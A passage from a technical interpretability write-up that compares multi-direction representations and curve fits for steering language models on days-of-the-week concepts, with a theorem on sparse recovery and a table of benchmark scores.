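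The alternative is to keep addition and give each name several directions. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder can recover a shape lying in a k-dimensional space if k of the directions span that space, the reconstruction error is small, and the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). For k = 2, the last condition requires the angle between any two directions to be between about 70 and 110 degrees.

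Non-negative coefficients make the theorem's condition harder to satisfy. Two directions with non-negative coefficients reach only a wedge of a plane, so a circle around the origin needs three. Three directions in one plane always include a pair within 60 degrees of parallel, which breaks the condition. Three perpendicular directions can surround the circle if its centre is offset from the origin, at right angles to the circle's plane, by at least 1.4 times the radius. Centring the data would remove this offset, which is another reason not to centre it.

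For steering, a flat region with several directions seems to work about as well as a curve. MAxBench fitted a closed curve through the days of the week and compared it with the flat methods:

| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, all days known | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve, some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Factor analysis | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
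| Differences between instance averages | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because the flat methods also had some days withheld. In that row, the curve had no advantage in any of the three models. These scores do not contradict the evidence of curvature, because the curve lies inside a flat region of slightly higher dimension.

The mixture of local regions in the earlier table comes from *From Directions to Regions* (2026). The method divides the activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions, and learns both from general text. It still assigns an activation unlike anything in the training text to the nearest region, even if that region describes it badly. On the days of the week, the method scored 1.55 in Qwen and only 0.32 in Llama.

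An anchored factorization could give each name a group of directions that share a support constraint, as SLiCC does for images with its cones. The labels would determine which directions belong together, which nothing in an ordinary SAE does. But Llama's hidden state has only 4,096 dimensions, so with 16 directions per name, the directions could all be independent for at most 256 names.

The label "weekday" alone would determine only the space that the group spans, but separate labels for the seven days could determine a direction for each day. The loop would then appear in the angles between these directions, with Tuesday's direction closest to Monday's and Wednesday's.
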